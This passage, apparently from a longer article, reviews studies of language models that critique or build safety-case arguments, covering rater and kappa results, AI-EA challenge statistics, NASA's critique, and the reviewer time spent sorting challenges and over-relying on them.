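| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.2 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

All four models explained their objections very clearly, but the rater found the objections only moderately useful. Yu and colleagues average the three qualities, which gives DeepSeek-R1 an overall score of 1.95 across the four steps. This average makes its reviews look better than an author would find them.

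The step-by-step instructions greatly improved the models' overall averages, from a range of 2.92–3.59 to 2.02–2.58 (lower is better). The worked example made little further difference, and it made every model's reviews of the arguments' structure less useful.

One of DeepSeek-R1's challenges was clear but not much help. It concerned software that predicts the movements of other vehicles around a driverless car. The challenge was that the operational test logs may not support the two claims that rest on them if they don't cover both design and operation comprehensively. With different labels, the same sentence would fit almost any evidence in any safety case. Somebody has to check the logs, which the model hadn't seen, to find out whether the challenge is valid.

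The models also made plain mistakes. In the argument for the pain-relief pump, two different claims have the label G3. The claim that overinfusion is mitigated has no support, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this. Gemini wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion also had no support. GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in one of its reviews, but across the experiments the models reliably found only about half of them. A few lines of code would find every duplicate every time, so it makes sense to leave such checks to conventional software.

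The models also raised false alarms about missing documents. When they checked whether the author had explained everything well enough, they often objected to references to documents that the researchers hadn't been able to supply. These objections don't help an author who has the documents.

Yu and colleagues also asked each model to score the arguments, and measured the agreement between models with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The twelve values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so an overall score from one of these models is weak evidence of an argument's quality. Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models instead of human experts to estimate confidence in a safety case, and argue that the estimates would be reproducible. The low agreement between models is a reason for caution about this proposal, because a reproducible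 estimate can still depend on the choice of model.

The study couldn't measure how many faults the models missed, because there was no agreed list of faults in the four arguments. Human experts didn't review the same arguments for comparison. The human judgement in the study is one researcher's opinion of the models' reviews.

### Challenges that engineers chose to keep

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower use, in which a model only proposes challenges and engineers decide what to do with them. The framework, AI-EA, builds on eliminative argumentation, which starts from the reasons to doubt a claim. The researchers generated 171 challenges to two industrial arguments: a 317-element argument for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider case mentioned earlier. Both are much larger than the arguments Yu and colleagues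 used.

Viger (2025) gave further results in a talk with the same title. Three reviewers assessed the 171 challenges. In a separate study, eight practitioners used AI-EA while working on safety cases.

| Who judged the challenges | Judgement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the two arguments | A reasonable doubt or a real error | 25% |
| Reviewers | Concrete about what is wrong, where and why | about 52% |
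| Reviewers | Too irrelevant or incoherent to repair | about 5% |
| Practitioners | Worth adding to their safety case | about 32% |

The developers confirmed about 43 of the 171 challenges. That is a respectable result for two arguments that experienced engineers had already worked on, although some of the doubts they confirmed may have been reasonable but unimportant. The first two rows also show that about half of the challenges were concrete but only a quarter were confirmed, so many concrete challenges must have been wrong, irrelevant or already answered.

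The practitioners found the challenges clear and easy to review. People alone found about 23% of the challenges in the study, and the model alone found about 30%. If both figures are shares of all the challenges found, people and the model both found the remaining 47%. Each would then have missed a substantial share that the other found, which is a good reason to use both.

The talk doesn't show whether AI-EA saves time. Viger describes the tool as extremely fast, but he is referring to the time the model takes, and he doesn't compare the hours practitioners worked with and without it. Several of the collaborators work at Critical Systems Labs, which has added the feature to its safety case software and so has some commercial interest in the results. The researchers did publish all 171 challenges and their assessments, so others can check them.

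Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used language models to find weaknesses in safety arguments. Two reviewers scored the what, where and why of each challenge as 0 (absent), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable), and they often disagreed. One challenge to the argument for a cruise control system was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of its radar sensing, so its failures might be unpredictable. This challenge scored 1 for what, 0 for where because it named no particular claim, and 2 for why.

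For the "why" scores in the cruise control argument, the reviewers agreed on 56% of the challenges. Given how often each of them used each score, chance alone would have produced about 57%. Kappa is therefore

(0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Both reviewers gave most challenges the top score, so chance agreement is high and a low kappa is more likely. But they disagreed on 44% of the challenges, so the table's figure of 52% might have been quite different with other reviewers. Agreement was highest on where the problem lay in the cruise control argument, with a kappa of 0.44.

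Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, using the challenges on which the reviewers agreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. (F1 combines how often a program's positive answers are right with the share of true cases it finds.) A project could use such a program to move vague challenges to the bottom of the list. However, the scores mostly measure how well someone has expressed a challenge, so the program could rank a false but specific and well-explained challenge above a reviewer's vague but correct suspicion.

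### NASA's doubts about the evidence

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed the research on language models and assurance arguments in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They found 14 works, only three of which were conference papers. The rest were workshop papers, preprints, theses and a position paper. Seven works proposed using models to write arguments, six to generate challenges and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic. Some works proposed more than one of these uses.

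Eight of the 14 works described a test of how well the models performed. In four works, researchers quizzed a model about the notation, for example by asking how many elements a goal structure has. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and that knowing the notation is very different from judging whether an aircraft is safe.

Six works tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one, the model had to find challenges to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half of the challenges on their list. But the examples in these tests came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model may just have repeated what it had read. The examples were also small, and Graydon and Lehman question whether they were good enough to be worth reproducing.

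These criticisms also apply to Yu and colleagues' study, because it used short published arguments. They are less damaging to AI-EA, because its arguments were large and the developers of those arguments judged whether each challenge was reasonable instead of comparing it with an existing list. Such a comparison would count a challenge missing from the list as an error, even though it may be the most valuable one.

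Graydon and Lehman also ask how searching for challenges relates to ordinary safety analysis. Many published challenges are system failures, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should find anyway, so a model's list may partly duplicate engineers' earlier work. A model could still be useful because its training data probably includes reports about many kinds of accident. Its list might include the overheating battery that was missing from the insulin pump's hazard log.

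Their main conclusion is that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy", which doesn't mean that the models fail. But they see good reasons to think that such tools could make systems less safe or fail to save money. One reason is that thinking is the expensive part of writing a safety argument, so automating the typing saves little. Another is that supervising a model differs from reviewing an argument, and nobody knows how well people supervise models.

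They compare the output of language models to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is text produced without regard for whether it is true. This is a serious problem if a model writes the safety argument. It matters less if the model raises challenges to the argument, because an engineer can check an objection whatever its source.

Graydon and Lehman also suggest that if models have learned common kinds of challenge from their training data, engineers could use a checklist of those challenges as a cheaper alternative. Greenwell and Knight's list of 33 faults would be a reasonable start. A checklist produces no false statements about the argument, but the reviewer has to work out how each item applies. A study that compared a model only with unaided reviewers would not show whether a checklist works as well as the model.

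### How the labour moves to sorting

When a model proposes the challenges, people spend less time thinking of objections and more time deciding which ones are real. Suppose, for example, that an argument has 80 faults and a model raises 200 challenges, 50 of which each identify a different fault. That is 25% of the challenges, the same proportion that AI-EA's developers confirmed.

| | The model raises a challenge | The model raises nothing |
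|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 50 true alarms | 30 missed faults |
| No fault | 150 false alarms | – |

If a reviewer takes 15 minutes to judge each challenge, sorting takes 50 hours, including 37.5 hours on false alarms. The reviewer will also make mistakes. With an error rate of 10% in both directions, they would reject 5 of the true alarms and accept 15 of the false ones. The author would receive 60 challenges, a quarter of them wrong, and 35 of the 80 faults would remain in the argument.

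In the previous section's model of manual review, questioning every decomposition took 340 hours. Replacing that work with sorting would save 290 hours, but nobody would then look for the 30 faults that the language model missed. Doing both would take 390 hours, so the language model's list would save labour only if it shortened the manual review by more than 50 hours, or about 15%.

The calculation is more favourable if the aim is to find more faults. Assume, as before, that the manual review catches 48 of the 80 faults (60%). If the model's successes are independent of the reviewers', 20 of its 50 true alarms will be faults the reviewers missed, and 18 of those will remain after the sorting. Each additional fault then takes less than three hours to find, compared with about seven hours for each fault in the manual review. The advantage shrinks if people and the model tend to find the same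 faults.

The assumed 15 minutes may be too short. A reviewer can almost immediately dismiss a challenge about a component that doesn't exist, but judging a plausible one may require reading several documents. More capable models will probably produce fewer absurd challenges, so the average challenge could take longer to judge. Sorting the challenges also requires someone who knows the system well.

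### When reviewers rely on the tool too much

Viger argues that a false challenge creates false doubt instead of false confidence, so it leads to excessive caution rather than danger. He contrasts this with an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automated braking is safe at night and gets the answer that infrared sensors make it safe, when the car has none. Such false reassurance is clearly worse than a false objection.

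This is a good argument for asking models for challenges instead of answers, but it applies only to individual challenges. A long list can create false confidence if a reviewer assumes that it includes everything important. If a model raised 40 challenges about an insulin pump's dosing software, a reviewer could work carefully through all 40 without considering that a patient might sleep through the alarm.

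Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, sets out four ways in which a model's analysis could narrow an engineer's own:

- The engineer looks mainly for the kinds of problem that the model has listed.
- Checking the list takes time away from searching for anything else.
- An engineer who finds a problem that the model didn't mention is more likely to doubt it.
- Managers see how quickly the model works and shorten the schedule.

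Siddique estimates that engineers given a model's output would spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking it. The paper is mainly theoretical and didn't measure this, but it cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Management consultancy differs from safety engineering, but both involve judging well-written text that may be wrong.

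As a simple precaution, engineers can write down their own challenges before they see the model's. Siddique's analysis suggests that this removes the first two effects. The third remains, because engineers may still drop a finding when they learn that the model didn't report it. The pressure on the schedule also remains. The practitioners who tried AI-EA reached a similar view, and found it especially useful as a check after a first pass. However, engineers still have to do the manual search, so a project that works this way should expect better reviews but little or no saving in hours.

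Recording which challenges came from a model, as the cards from Gohar and colleagues allow, would also show a later reviewer whether people had added anything to the model's list.

These precautions may be hard to maintain as the tools become normal. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI will in future have to justify *not* using it.

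### Studies from 2026

Most of these results come from models that are now old. The four models Yu and colleagues tested came out between May 2024 and May 2025, and AI-EA's challenges date from 2024 at the latest. Rohlinger and colleagues' paper appeared online in July 2026 but analyses the same AI-EA challenges. No one seems to have published a test of a leading 2026 model reviewing a GSN safety case.

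Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of the kind Gemini made with the two claims labelled G3, so the published error rates are a poor guide to current tools. Better models wouldn't make up for missing documents, though, since even an expert can't judge a test report without reading it.

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to the documents. Their program searches the manufacturer's files for evidence as it builds CAE arguments that a wildfire monitoring system meets European cybersecurity rules. It runs on the company's own computers, so confidential files don't go to an outside service. The main model, from the Qwen family, is small enough to run there and isn't a leading one.

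The program produced 70 arguments with 356 items of evidence, and 307 of these (86%) referred to a source. The other 49 may point to gaps in the manufacturer's documentation. Ikhwantri and colleagues note that the 86% measures whether a reference exists, not whether the evidence is correct. A reviewing tool could use the same kind of search to open a test report before objecting to it.

They also trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement in an argument supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an independent auditor's records, but the test had no more than 30 pairs of statements. The training is a greater limitation, because Ikhwantri and colleagues created examples of missing support by pairing evidence with claims it had no direct link to, such as an unrelated claim at the same level. A model can learn to recognise irrelevant support this way, but its training includes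 few examples of support that is relevant but incomplete. It could easily accept the insulin pump's three sub-claims without flagging that the hazard log might be incomplete.
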